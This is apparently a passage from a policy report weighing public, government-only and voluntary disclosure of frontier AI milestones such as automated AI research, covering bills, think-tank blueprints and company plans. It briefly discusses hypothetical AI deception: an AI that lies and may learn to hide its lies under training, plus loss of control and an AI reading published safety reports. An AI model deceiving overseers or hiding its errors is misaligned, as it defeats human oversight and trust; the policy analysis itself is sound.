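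The bill would also stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers to disclose a model's capabilities in connection with catastrophic risk. That would leave states little room to pass milestone rules of their own. The effect on SB 53 is less certain, because a court would have to decide whether "new" covers duties that existed before the federal law. An earlier draft of the wider package would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the corresponding section of the July bill has no end date.

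Efforts to revise the bill have focused on containment, meaning measures that keep a model within its limits. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add such measures after the Hugging Face incident and hoped for a committee session on the bill in September. Containment rules could make internal models safer to use, but they would not reveal what those models could do.

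The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), another bipartisan House bill, is mainly about products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would write rules requiring companies to disclose information about the models they provide, including training data, computing power and performance on tests. Some of the information would go to the public and some only to the FTC. The listed test subjects include medical advice, elections, cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not AI research. The bill mentions disclosure "before commercial deployment", so the FTC could perhaps require a filing shortly before launch. The rules would not cover a model, however capable, that a company never provided to users.

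This focus reflects the sponsors' aim. Representative Don Beyer told Bloomberg Government (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026) that he wanted the public to have some insight into how companies train and test their models, without making them give away their "secret sauce". But Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, thought the bill was designed more to encourage lawsuits than to improve transparency.

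Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford put forward a bipartisan bill that would have the FTC enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The same four senators had earlier written to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the dangers of chatbots to children. They asked for timely and consistent disclosures "around model releases", according to a press release collected by Capitol Releases. The letters suggest that the senators' main concern is products that people already use, though the bill could go further.

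None of these proposals was close to becoming law in the autumn. In September, LegiScan, which tracks legislation, listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by the middle of that month, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. Any bill Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

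### Does reaching a milestone trigger a report today?

No current rule described here requires a developer to tell the public or a government when a model reaches a defined level of ability. The European notice comes closest, because a developer may have to send it before release, but it depends on how much computing went into the model. Incident rules apply once something has gone wrong. A developer might mention a milestone in its quarterly summary to California if it thought the milestone was relevant to catastrophic risk, but only state officials would read the summary.

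If the events of *AI 2027* took place under today's laws, California might learn of the superhuman coder from a company summary by the end of March or June, depending on the company's schedule, if the company's assessment covered it. The public might not learn of it until July.

A company could still commit itself to disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so if a company promised in its framework to announce publicly when AI had automated a stated share of its research, California could enforce that promise. The company could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and explain why.

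## The case for telling the public

A company that promised in its safety framework to announce an internal capability milestone would be doing roughly what Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball asked for in their October 2024 TIME article, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. Kokotajlo and Ball, who was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, had taken opposite sides on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. They still disagreed about the bill when they wrote the article.

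### A notice that leaves out the method

Under one proposal, the public would learn when a developer first observes that a model has reached a "novel and major capability", as judged against the developer's own safety plan. The developer would not have to explain how it achieved the capability, and the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, could publish the notice without naming the company. Companies would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, publish safety cases for internal models, and work under a law that protects whistleblowers. Each measure could be a legal duty or a voluntary commitment.

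Ball gave an example on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Anthropic sorts its models by AI Safety Level (ASL). If the company became convinced that a model had moved from ASL-2 to ASL-3, the public and the government would hear about it. Companies without a safety plan would have to publish one.

Ball and Kokotajlo supported the notice for different reasons. Ball doubted that anyone could write good rules for such an uncertain period, but he thought better information would improve the incentives of companies, their employees and officials. Kokotajlo wanted the government to take some decisions away from companies, and he saw transparency as preparation for stronger rules. People who want little regulation and people who want a lot can therefore both support the notice, though they might well disagree about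 what to do when the first notice arrives.

### What Kokotajlo added in 2025

In his April 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo endorsed the joint proposals and went further. He recommended four things:

- Chief executives would promise not to train AGI in secret. They could add that secret training may turn out to be impossible, so even a sceptic could sign.
- Once a model reached a set score on certain benchmarks, the company would post its best internal results on every capability measure of interest.
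- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to all the models the company was still using internally, so that they could look for faults and do alignment research.
- The company would publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite comments. Employees could criticise it online without asking the company to vet their posts.

Kokotajlo called the list his "current stab" at policy and said he was more confident about the danger than about any particular remedy. He did not name the benchmarks or the scores. The list would require much more of a company than the 2024 notice, and the arguments for disclosure support some parts of it better than others.

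### Democratic consent

The large AI companies have all said that democratic debate should settle AI policy. In TIME, Kokotajlo and Ball reply that nobody can hold such a debate if the public, and even many experts, do not know what the companies are building. An uninformed public could pass harmful laws or fail to act when action was needed.

They also argue that telling a few officials would not be enough. If only the companies and the top of the US government knew about a system that could change the world, they say, the imbalance of power would be incompatible with a republican form of government. On this view, citizens have a claim to the information even if officials would use it well.

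OpenAI now makes much the same case in *Research acceleration* (2026), which argues that people everywhere need to understand where frontier AI is heading to have a meaningful say in it, and that information about risks and incidents is not enough. The company wants the law to require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Its support is notable because it would bear this duty itself. But a regular report on measures the company helps choose is easier for it to accept than having to disclose a milestone at an awkward time.

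Consent usually includes the ability to refuse, but none of these proposals would let the public stop a company. Disclosure makes consent possible only if some institution can act on the public's decision.

### More people checking the safety claims

Kokotajlo told The Cognitive Revolution that when he worked at OpenAI, he often raised safety worries with colleagues in the cafeteria. Some took the worries seriously, some expected to solve the problems later, and others dismissed them. He wanted academics to be part of that conversation.

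Kokotajlo gave an example of a decision he would not leave to a few insiders. A company has automated most of its research and finds that its AI is sometimes dishonest, although training was supposed to prevent this. Stopping would mean falling behind. One proposal is to penalise the AI for every lie the company has caught and continue once no more turn up. That might make the AI honest, or it might teach the AI to hide its lies better. The people deciding have a strong commercial reason to believe the AI has become honest, and he thinks people in that position tend to underestimate risks without realising it.

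A public safety case, which no regulator would have to approve, would let people with less at stake examine this reasoning. Kokotajlo thought that for GPT-4, a paragraph explaining that the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe would have been enough. Safety cases would get longer as models improved and critics demanded better answers.

In his AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo expects openness to bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. He gives no calculation, but the lower part of the range is plausible. If 10,000 outsiders each spent a tenth of their time studying a company's models, their work would equal that of 1,000 full-time researchers. That is 20 times the 50 people who work on safety and security at OpenBrain in *AI 2027*. More users also tend to find more faults, as Anthropic learned when its staff used Mythos Preview widely.

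All of this extra checking would depend on the safety case and access to the models. A notice that a company has reached a milestone gives outside scientists nothing to test, although they could use it to decide when to start asking for more.

### A check on concentrated power

The argument from power applies even if the AI does exactly what its owners want. Kokotajlo pointed out on The Cognitive Revolution that dictators have never fully controlled their armies, because soldiers belong to the society they police. Company leaders with an obedient workforce of AIs would not face that limit. Ball feared a future in which the CIA, a trading firm and a drug company had superintelligence and ordinary people did not.

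Ball, now at OpenAI, has since developed this argument there. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) writes that governments have always needed people as soldiers, officials and taxpayers, so rulers have had to bargain with them. If machines can fight, administer and produce revenue, rulers may no longer need to bargain. He considers this kind of risk the largest in the long run. He wants a balance in which no small group can dominate, but he does not want to spread power as widely as possible, since that could let any malicious person harm millions.

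If Ball is right, the timing of disclosure matters a great deal, because people can use a warning while companies and governments still depend on their work, money and votes. A company still depends on the public in all these ways when it automates its own research, which is a reason to require disclosure then rather than at a later milestone. Kokotajlo claims only that a better-informed society would make an extreme seizure of power less likely. Ball opens his post with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" can restrain power, and a disclosure law would have the same weakness unless courts, legislators or employees are ready to act on what they learn.

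### Why Kokotajlo gave up his earlier view

Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI was harmful because it would cause an intense race, and the winner would be a company that neglected safety or used its AI to seize power. In the AI Futures Project essay, he gives several reasons for changing his mind.

He now believes that the race is happening anyway and rivals are already going about as fast as they can, so announcements would do little to speed it up. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing, whether or not the American public does. He notes that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

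He had also thought of openness too simply, with published model weights at one extreme and near-total secrecy at the other. He now favours something in between. The public would know what the newest systems can do, and scientists could study them and criticise the safety case, but terrorists would not get the weights.

His view of power also changed. He once thought the best protection was for good people to build AGI first. He now thinks that even good people would be tempted to abuse their position in the confusion, and that power need not become so concentrated. This reason for disclosure would still hold if he were wrong about the race. Disclosure would then have the real drawback of speeding up rivals, which would have to be weighed against the danger of leaving a few people in control.

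### The costs he accepts

Kokotajlo concedes that his measures differ greatly from what companies would choose and that "various bad actors" would learn some things sooner. He thinks company leaders and the White House will exaggerate the second risk. In his view, China's spies and hackers would probably discover most of the information anyway, and a safety case would not help China build AI faster.

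This reply works best against a government with a large intelligence service. A criminal group or a small rival company has no spies inside OpenAI and could learn something new from a leaderboard of internal results. The essay also barely discusses the risks of giving 10,000 people access to a model. If one in a thousand misused it, that would be ten people misusing something like Mythos Preview, though monitoring would catch some of them. The access would also take computing power from a company's own experiments.

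The 2024 notice largely avoids these costs, since it gives nobody access to a model and does not describe how the company built it.

### Who decides that a capability is major

The developer writes the thresholds in its safety plan and also judges whether a model has crossed one. Ball defends this by arguing that officials do not yet know enough to write better thresholds, which was probably true in 2024. But a company that wanted to avoid notices could set its thresholds high or describe them vaguely.

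The events of 2026 show that whether a company must disclose a milestone depends on the rule's wording. Under the 2024 proposal, Anthropic would not have had to notify the public about Mythos Preview's ability to speed up AI research, even though it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. On Ball's podcast account, a company must give notice when it is "really convinced", so OpenAI could have waited, because it had only failed to rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The word "novel" is also ambiguous, since it could mean new to the company or new to the world. Under the second reading, only the first developer to reach a milestone would have to report it.

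A rule based on what a company "first observes" is especially hard to apply to research automation. Ball writes in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that the change is unlikely to come as one recognisable event and that in an important sense it is already under way.

Kokotajlo's benchmark trigger reduces the company's discretion, because anyone can compare a score with a threshold set in advance. Someone still has to choose the tests and replace them when they become too easy for the models, as many of Anthropic's did.

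### Whether the notice could stay anonymous

Kokotajlo and Ball name four companies at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta. If one of them triggered an anonymous notice, each of the others could rule itself out and would have only three candidates left. Recent launches, leaks and staff gossip would narrow the list further.

Ball's example would identify the company immediately, because ASL-3 is Anthropic's term. The institute could translate every company's thresholds into a common scale, but the companies test for different things, and readers would learn less from a notice vague enough to fit all of them. The article's other measures would also make it hard for a company to stay anonymous for long, since it would have to publish a safety case for its new internal model.

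Anonymity also works against the reasons for telling the public. People cannot question a company's leaders or limit their power without knowing who they are. An anonymous notice would mainly be useful as a warning that a capability now exists. In Kokotajlo's 2025 version, companies post their results themselves, and he does not mention anonymity.

### What the public could do with a notice

People can prepare for some capabilities. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that companies should disclose a capability close to when they notice it, so that the public has longer to get ready. For example, if a model can help design biological weapons, biosecurity experts can start work on defences. But a confidential warning would also let them start, so this is a weaker argument for telling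 everyone.

It is harder to say how a hospital or a city should prepare for automated AI research. Legislators are best placed to respond. They could hold hearings, demand the safety case or move a bill forward, and journalists and voters could press them to act. Kokotajlo admits that the same small and biased group would still make the important decisions, though a wider range of people would join the discussion. In *AI 2027*, Congress issues subpoenas, but the worse of the two endings is still possible.

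The public would also need to know more than that a company had reached a milestone. OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight-hour days of work by AI agents) for every day of human work. It also said that people still set the research priorities and that high-level planning made up a very small share of what the agents produced. Readers can debate whether those facts are alarming, but a notice that a company had reached its research threshold would leave out nearly everything they need for that debate.

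Public pressure on a single model might achieve less than expected. In August, OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on Astra. In the following week, the computing power OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, a type of post-training, on models of that class fell by 59%, but increased work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI imposed the restrictions itself to improve security, so the total did not need to fall. But if legislators wanted to slow research, a notice about one model would draw their attention to only part of that research.

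### What Ball thinks now

After leaving the Trump administration, where he worked on AI policy in 2025, Ball wrote a draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025). It covers companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years. The bill treats the first time a model reaches a dangerous threshold in the company's own framework as a "critical safety incident", the same category as the theft of unreleased weights.

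The duty to tell the public is weaker than in 2024. Under the draft, companies would have to publish their frameworks and state in them whom they notify after an incident and how quickly, so a company could promise to inform only the government. The draft's examples of dangerous capabilities include weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and escape from control, but not AI research. The draft would also stop states from imposing new disclosure duties on developers for three years.

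Ball wanted the public to know about companies that release nothing. In *Be It Enacted*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which plans to offer no product until it reaches superintelligence. He thinks it is "obviously in the public interest" to understand how such a company handles the risks.

By February 2026, Dean Ball was more worried about whether anyone would believe what companies disclosed. His Hyperdimensional essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares the new state laws to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts in a world without auditors. He wants private bodies, under federal supervision, to check companies' safety claims and report both publicly and privately. This adds to his 2024 view, which relied mainly on whistleblowers to keep companies honest.

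In July 2026 Ball joined OpenAI to lead a team on frontier policy. In his announcement, Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, he says he will keep his editorial independence and may publicly disagree with the company. He has not withdrawn the 2024 proposal, but he now has a professional interest in how such rules affect OpenAI. The company's plan, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), came out a month before he arrived. It recommends redacted public reports on progress toward recursive self-improvement and says companies should share measurements of that progress with CAISI. Its rule for reporting critical safety incidents covers only deployed models.

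## The case for telling only the government

A developer's figures on how much of its research AI now does would be useful to regulators, but also to its competitors. Several proposals therefore require companies to tell officials about a milestone, or give them the measurements that would reveal one, while the public sees little or nothing.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of this position. It proposes that developers report details of current and planned training runs only to the government. Evidence of dangerous capabilities would also go to independent experts and to other developers that submit their own reports. The government body receiving these reports would need the security to protect them, the expertise to understand them, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond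 impartially. Kolt and colleagues thought governments would need time and talent to meet these requirements.

### What ARI would make companies file

The most detailed proposal of this kind is ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the second test counts spending, not revenue, the proposal could cover a company with nothing to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence, to which SB 53's main duties would not apply. The regulator would review the computing threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

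Much of the disclosure the blueprint calls for would be public. Companies would publish safety frameworks that meet federal minimum standards, system cards when they release models, and regular risk reports. The frameworks would have to cover five areas of risk, including cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, and state when the company would notify federal authorities about each. The blueprint counts internal use as "deployment" throughout.

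Only research automation has its own programme of confidential filings, and ARI gives three reasons for this. Faster research could increase all the other risks and outpace the process for updating standards. Human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so the government has to set up reporting early. And companies now hold the evidence on whether automation leads to runaway acceleration or soon stalls, and they have reasons to keep it private.

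Companies would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change, a deadline that ARI adapts from securities law. A quarterly filing would include:

- the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work in each of four categories of research
- the share of the AI's output that a person examined
- an account of whether human oversight was meaningful, for example whether staff could step in before the AI's work went into wider use, and whether it arrived slowly enough for them to check
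- the company's own estimates, such as the hours of researchers' work that AI replaced, but only as a supplement

After a material change, the company would file measurements of the increase in automation and list any steps in the safety framework that the change triggered.

ARI puts computing shares first because examiners can check them against a company's records. They are still an imperfect measure of automation, because a company could spend most of its computing power on routine experiments that AI runs alone while people make every important decision.

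The filings would be confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Companies would publish summaries for only one of the four categories, "safety, evaluation, and oversight", which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. People could therefore learn how much of a company's safety testing is done by AI, but not how much of its work on making models more capable. ARI does not name the other three categories. The government would also publish an annual report combining the companies' data.

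Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep the required records, but not for mistakes they found and corrected in good faith. ARI also promises that "no developer is ever penalized for a truthful disclosure alone", but an honest filing could still lead to an examination, stricter reporting duties and tougher standards in the next cycle. Kolt and colleagues suggested protecting companies from legal liability that arises from their reports, whereas ARI rules out any immunity under state law for companies that comply.

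In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on an ARI framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. That description matches the August filings and includes no additional duty. By then, a task force under Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman, was shaping the government's relationship with developers, which made it an obvious audience for the proposal.

### Other routes to an official reader

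ARI's plan is for one country, while *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) is written for several. The paper followed a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its co-authors come from institutions in China and the West. It recommends that developers "rapidly disclose" to their home governments any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges or grows because of AI-accelerated research, including risks from internal models.

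Their main reason is what they call adaptation lag, in which safety measures and government fall behind quickly changing capabilities. They argue that society's ability to protect itself depends on how long the government knows about a dangerous capability before malicious or careless people get it. An early report from the company lengthens that time.

Clymer and colleagues tie the disclosure duty to a demanding threshold. Developers should have it in place by the time AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, perhaps within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run. They treat the automation of most research inside a company as a separate and possibly earlier threshold, and they do not attach disclosure to it. A company with a superhuman coder would have to report only if it saw a potentially catastrophic risk. They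 describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". Under this plan, American companies would report to Washington and Chinese companies to Beijing, and neither government would necessarily learn what the other knew.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has a more practical standard, in which Delaney and colleagues explain how companies can write the internal-use reports that California, New York and Europe's Code of Practice already call for. A company first asks whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released, because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or comes from a new training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If so, the company checks whether its last safety case still holds. If not, it should send the regulator an update within 14 days. Quarterly reports are meant to catch small changes that add up to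 a large one.

In each safety case, the company assesses whether an AI, or an employee misusing one, has the means, motive and opportunity to cause serious harm. An increase in any of the three requires an update, so a large gain in research ability would normally require one even if the safeguards had not changed. To measure means, Delaney and colleagues suggest figures such as the share of engineering tasks a model can complete in the company's own code, and the cost of running AI for research compared with researchers' salaries. Companies would also have to present the best counterarguments to their own safety conclusions. Most of the report could appear in a redacted public summary, but the part on insider threats would go to regulators in a confidential annex.

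Under OpenAI's June 2026 plan, CAISI would urgently develop benchmarks and other indicators of recursive self-improvement. Developers would share their own measurements with CAISI, and private assessors certified by CAISI would check them periodically. The plan does not require companies to give notice when they reach a milestone between assessments. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but it could only recommend changes, and a company could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline.

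The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, objected that OpenAI's plan assumes a new industry of private assessors. It argued that government assessments could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to cover.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress in June, comes closer to a milestone rule than any of these plans. It would have developers report to the Secretary of Commerce. A passage quoted by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would require companies to report an unreleased model that had shown, "when unprompted", that it could automate AI research or substantially speed it up. "Unprompted" could be a large loophole, since a company might argue that its model does research only because staff tell it to.

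### Why keep the audience small

Supporters of confidential reporting hope it will make companies more candid. A company that expects its reports to become public will word them carefully and may avoid looking for bad news. Charnock and colleagues worry that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely, and they cite research suggesting that confidential reviews make companies more open. Kolt and colleagues similarly worry that companies might make safety tests less rigorous if they had to disclose the results.

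However, a company may fear its regulator more than it fears the press. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality cannot stop officials from finding a company's practices inadequate. Confidentiality also removes a check on dishonesty, because an employee can challenge a false figure in a public report, but most employees would never see a confidential filing. Secrecy may lead honest companies to report more fully but make dishonest ones harder to catch, which leaves more work for ARI's examiners.

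The second argument is that public disclosure could reveal trade secrets. Figures on computing power could show competitors where a company is concentrating its research, or that it has begun a large training run, well before release. The Institute for Progress considers these concerns manageable. It thinks the leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand most of the industry-level technical measures, and that the public interest in how far each company has automated its research outweighs commercial sensitivity. It makes an exception for some cutting-edge breakthroughs that foreign companies do not know about.

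Yet the Institute for Progress does not want a law that forces companies to publish these figures. It would rely on employees and industry bodies to press for openness, and limit legal mandates to matters such as risk management and incidents. Companies would publish their data, but they could choose to withhold it. ARI's plan would make it much harder to hide a milestone because reporting would be compulsory, though few people could see the data.

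Security is a good reason to keep some details from the public. A description of how a company monitors its staff could help a malicious employee avoid detection. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which experts try to break into their systems, and warn that a misbehaving AI might read published reports. But these dangers come from describing safeguards, and disclosing that AI now does most of a company's research would tell an attacker very little about how to break in. Confidential filings also create a security risk, because a single government archive would hold sensitive information about every leading American developer.

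The last argument is that officials can act on what they learn. They can test a model using classified information, or quietly warn a power company about a new kind of cyberattack. Under ARI's blueprint, senior officials could also order a company to stop developing or using a model. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and a milestone in research automation would seldom meet that standard on its own. ARI expects such orders to be rare, because each company's framework would already have to set out the conditions for stopping.

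Under most of the other plans, officials would have less power to respond. Clymer and colleagues say that governments might need new legal powers to intervene quickly. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted such a power. If that power applied only to releases, a company could still use a blocked model for its own research.

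### Can officials be trusted with the news?

The Institute for Progress believes the US government lacks the institutions to keep up as companies automate AI research. It wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and earlier recommended a staff of 184. OpenAI likewise says CAISI should build its expertise before taking on major new duties.

The paperwork should be manageable. Five companies filing every quarter would produce 20 regular filings a year, plus a few after material changes. Understanding the filings would be harder, since an official would have to judge whether a sudden rise in automated work came from a breakthrough or a change in bookkeeping. ARI proposes permanent oversight teams like those the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks, and the Institute for Progress would place CAISI staff inside the companies. Either measure would help but would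 cost more than a reporting rule.

Competent officials might still want to keep a milestone secret. An administration that sees AI as a contest with China may be glad an American company is ahead and may not want to start a public argument about slowing down. In *AI 2027*, the White House helps guard OpenBrain's secrets.

In its September letter to Senate leaders, ARI complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the newest models could do. Its own blueprint would only partly solve this. The regulator would see the detailed figures, but Congress would have to rely on the published summaries and the annual report unless the law gave it access to more.

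Officials could also misuse what they learn. An official who knew that a company had automated its research could buy its shares, favour it or press it to share the model with an intelligence agency. According to ARI, the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, confidential filings would give officials more information for decisions that outsiders cannot check.

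The blueprint does limit official power. Only senior officials in named posts could issue emergency orders, courts would review them, and the whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. But these limits apply to formal orders and would do little about a private conversation between an official and a chief executive. Misuse would be harder to hide if several parties read the disclosures. The FRONTIER Act would allow this by letting state attorneys general receive companies' summaries.

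### What each audience can do

A confidential report works best when officials can reduce the danger without public support. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, the government can help the software's makers fix them before attackers hear about the capability. An immediate public announcement might prompt others to look for the same flaws.

If a company has automated its own research, a software update can't address the risks, but the government might fund more safety research, negotiate with other countries or limit how fast companies proceed. Those are political choices about who gains power and who bears the risk, and an agency that receives a filing has no authority to make most of them. Legislators and voters have that authority, but they can use it only if they know there is a decision to make.

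| Possible response | Government alone | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the report | Examiners can inspect records and test the model, if the law allows | Experts and former employees can challenge what the company publishes |
| Reducing an immediate danger | Officials can warn defenders privately and perhaps order a halt | People can take precautions, but attackers also hear the news |
| Changing the law | Officials can advise Congress | Voters and journalists can put pressure on Congress |
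| Responding if officials do nothing | Depends on leaks or whistleblowers | Legislators can hold hearings and companies' critics can organise |

Telling only the government is therefore least suited to research automation, the subject for which ARI designed its confidential filings. Confidentiality could help a regulator get the detailed data it needs to write sensible standards, since companies might resist publishing it. But the public could still receive a short notice that one company had automated most of its research.

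### Designs in between

Charnock and colleagues propose two levels of reporting. A company would publish a general account of its internal models and give regulators or trusted outside evaluators a more detailed one, sometimes under a non-disclosure agreement. It would report whenever its internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. If it could not answer all their questions, it should give priority to four:

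- which kinds of worrying behaviour it monitors and how it plans to respond
- how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models
- which safety measures it has in place
- how it reviews changes to its training process, and what share a human expert checks

A full public answer to the second question could reveal a milestone. But until the risks of disclosure are clearer, Charnock and colleagues would let companies decide what to make public. So a company could tell its regulator that AI does most of its research and tell everyone else only that its internal models are "more capable at coding".

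Delayed publication would remove some of that discretion. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could first tell auditors and regulators how their internal models relate to public ones, then publish the information soon afterwards. A law could treat milestones the same way and set the publication date in advance. Competitors would not get the news while it was most valuable, and officials could not keep it secret indefinitely. The delay would have to be short. If AI made algorithmic progress four times as fast, as the superhuman coder does in *AI 2027*, a company would make about a year of normal progress in 90 days.

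Publishing only aggregate figures hides which company has reached a milestone, and it can hide the milestone too. Suppose AI autonomously uses 35% of the research computing at each of five companies. If one company's share jumps to 60%, the average rises only to 40%, which could look like steady progress across the industry. A competitor still at 35% would learn more than the public, because it could work out that the other four had gained 25 percentage points between them. Publishing the highest figure alongside the average would solve most of this problem without naming the company, although competitors might guess which one it was.

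### One imagined report

Suppose the company with the jump to 60% discovers it on Monday, 1 March 2027. The jump is in research on new training methods. The company's staff now examine 5% of the AI's output, down from 20%, and nothing has gone wrong.

| Design | When officials hear | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| ARI's filings | By Friday, 5 March | Perhaps the drop in human review, and later an industry average |
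| Clymer and colleagues | "Rapidly", if the company sees a potentially catastrophic risk | Nothing |
| Delaney and colleagues | By 15 March, if the safety case no longer holds | A redacted summary |
| OpenAI's plan | When the company next shares its measurements | A redacted report on progress |
| Charnock and colleagues | When the company decides the change is significant, or within 90 days of its last report | A general account, with details the company chooses |
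| ARI's filings, published after 90 days | By 5 March | Both figures, on 3 June |

ARI's regulator would get the most useful report, and quickly. It could ask why human review had fallen so far and send examiners to inspect the records. Whether the public learned about the fall would depend on how the regulator defined "oversight" in its rules for public summaries. The 60% figure would stay confidential, because research on training methods falls outside the one public category.

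The other designs give the company more discretion to delay disclosure. It could decide that the jump had not created a catastrophic risk, that its safety case still held, or that the change was not yet significant. Each decision might be reasonable, and with no incident to investigate, an outsider would have little reason to question it. Delayed publication is the only design in the table that would guarantee that the public learns the 60% figure, though by June the company might already have used the model to build its successor.

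## The case for voluntary disclosure, and its record since 2024

OpenAI concluded that Astra might have cyber capabilities and published its notice the next day. No law required the notice, and it came sooner than the four business days ARI would allow for reporting a change in research automation. Supporters of voluntary disclosure can therefore cite Astra as evidence that companies sometimes do more than a mandate would require. How typical Astra is depends on what else developers have announced since late 2024 and what they have left for others to report.

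### Reasons to leave it to developers

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) calls rigid government standards "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods become outdated within months. Lawmakers who want a milestone rule have to define a milestone, and any tests they use to define it would have the same problem.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. A law that required disclosure above a certain ExploitBench score might have covered Astra, but the score could not have distinguished Astra from a stronger model.

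OpenAI's threshold was still usable because the company had written it in words. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Outdated tests are a good reason to keep benchmark scores out of statutes, but a law could still refer to a described level of ability. The drawback is that someone has to judge whether a model has reached that level. OpenAI announced that Astra had Critical capabilities 25 days after announcing that it could not rule them out.

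Anthropic supports some mandates. Its 2025 proposal would require the largest developers, perhaps those with $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research or capital, to publish safety frameworks and system cards. It would also make it illegal for them to lie about following their frameworks. But system cards would be due at deployment, so a company could still choose whether to announce a milestone it reached earlier. Anthropic argues that a law would prevent companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful. The same reasoning applies before release, when a company has even more freedom to stay silent.

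Requiring a company to disclose what it finds also gives it a reason not to look, as Kolt and colleagues feared. OpenAI published its August notice while it was still testing Astra. If a mistaken report could have brought a fine, its lawyers might have preferred to wait for firmer results. These risks are a reason to protect honest preliminary reports from penalties and to require testing as well as reporting. They are a weaker reason to reject mandatory disclosure altogether, since companies also test models to sell them and to protect their own systems.

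Compliance would take time and computing power. Charnock and colleagues concede that reliable results are hard to get from some of the most relevant benchmarks, such as RE-Bench for AI research and SWE-Bench Pro for software engineering. They would limit the burden by asking for scores only after major updates to internal models or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. They also point out that companies already run these tests for releases.

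A notice based on existing results takes much less work. OpenAI's August notice was about a page long. Making Astra safer to work with took more resources. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It would have needed that computing power even if it had told nobody about the model.

The remaining argument is that developers already publish a good deal. Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it was not making generally available. Charnock and colleagues add that Anthropic also disclosed an average fourfold productivity gain among staff who used the model. The Institute for Progress would leave even figures on research automation to voluntary publication. This argument depends on what companies do when they have something awkward to report, so it has to be checked against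 individual cases.

### The o3 preview

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The software developer Simon Willison recorded in his notes on the broadcast that o3 scored 96.7% on a competition mathematics test, compared with 83.3% for OpenAI's earlier o1. OpenAI began accepting applications that day from researchers who wanted to help with safety testing.

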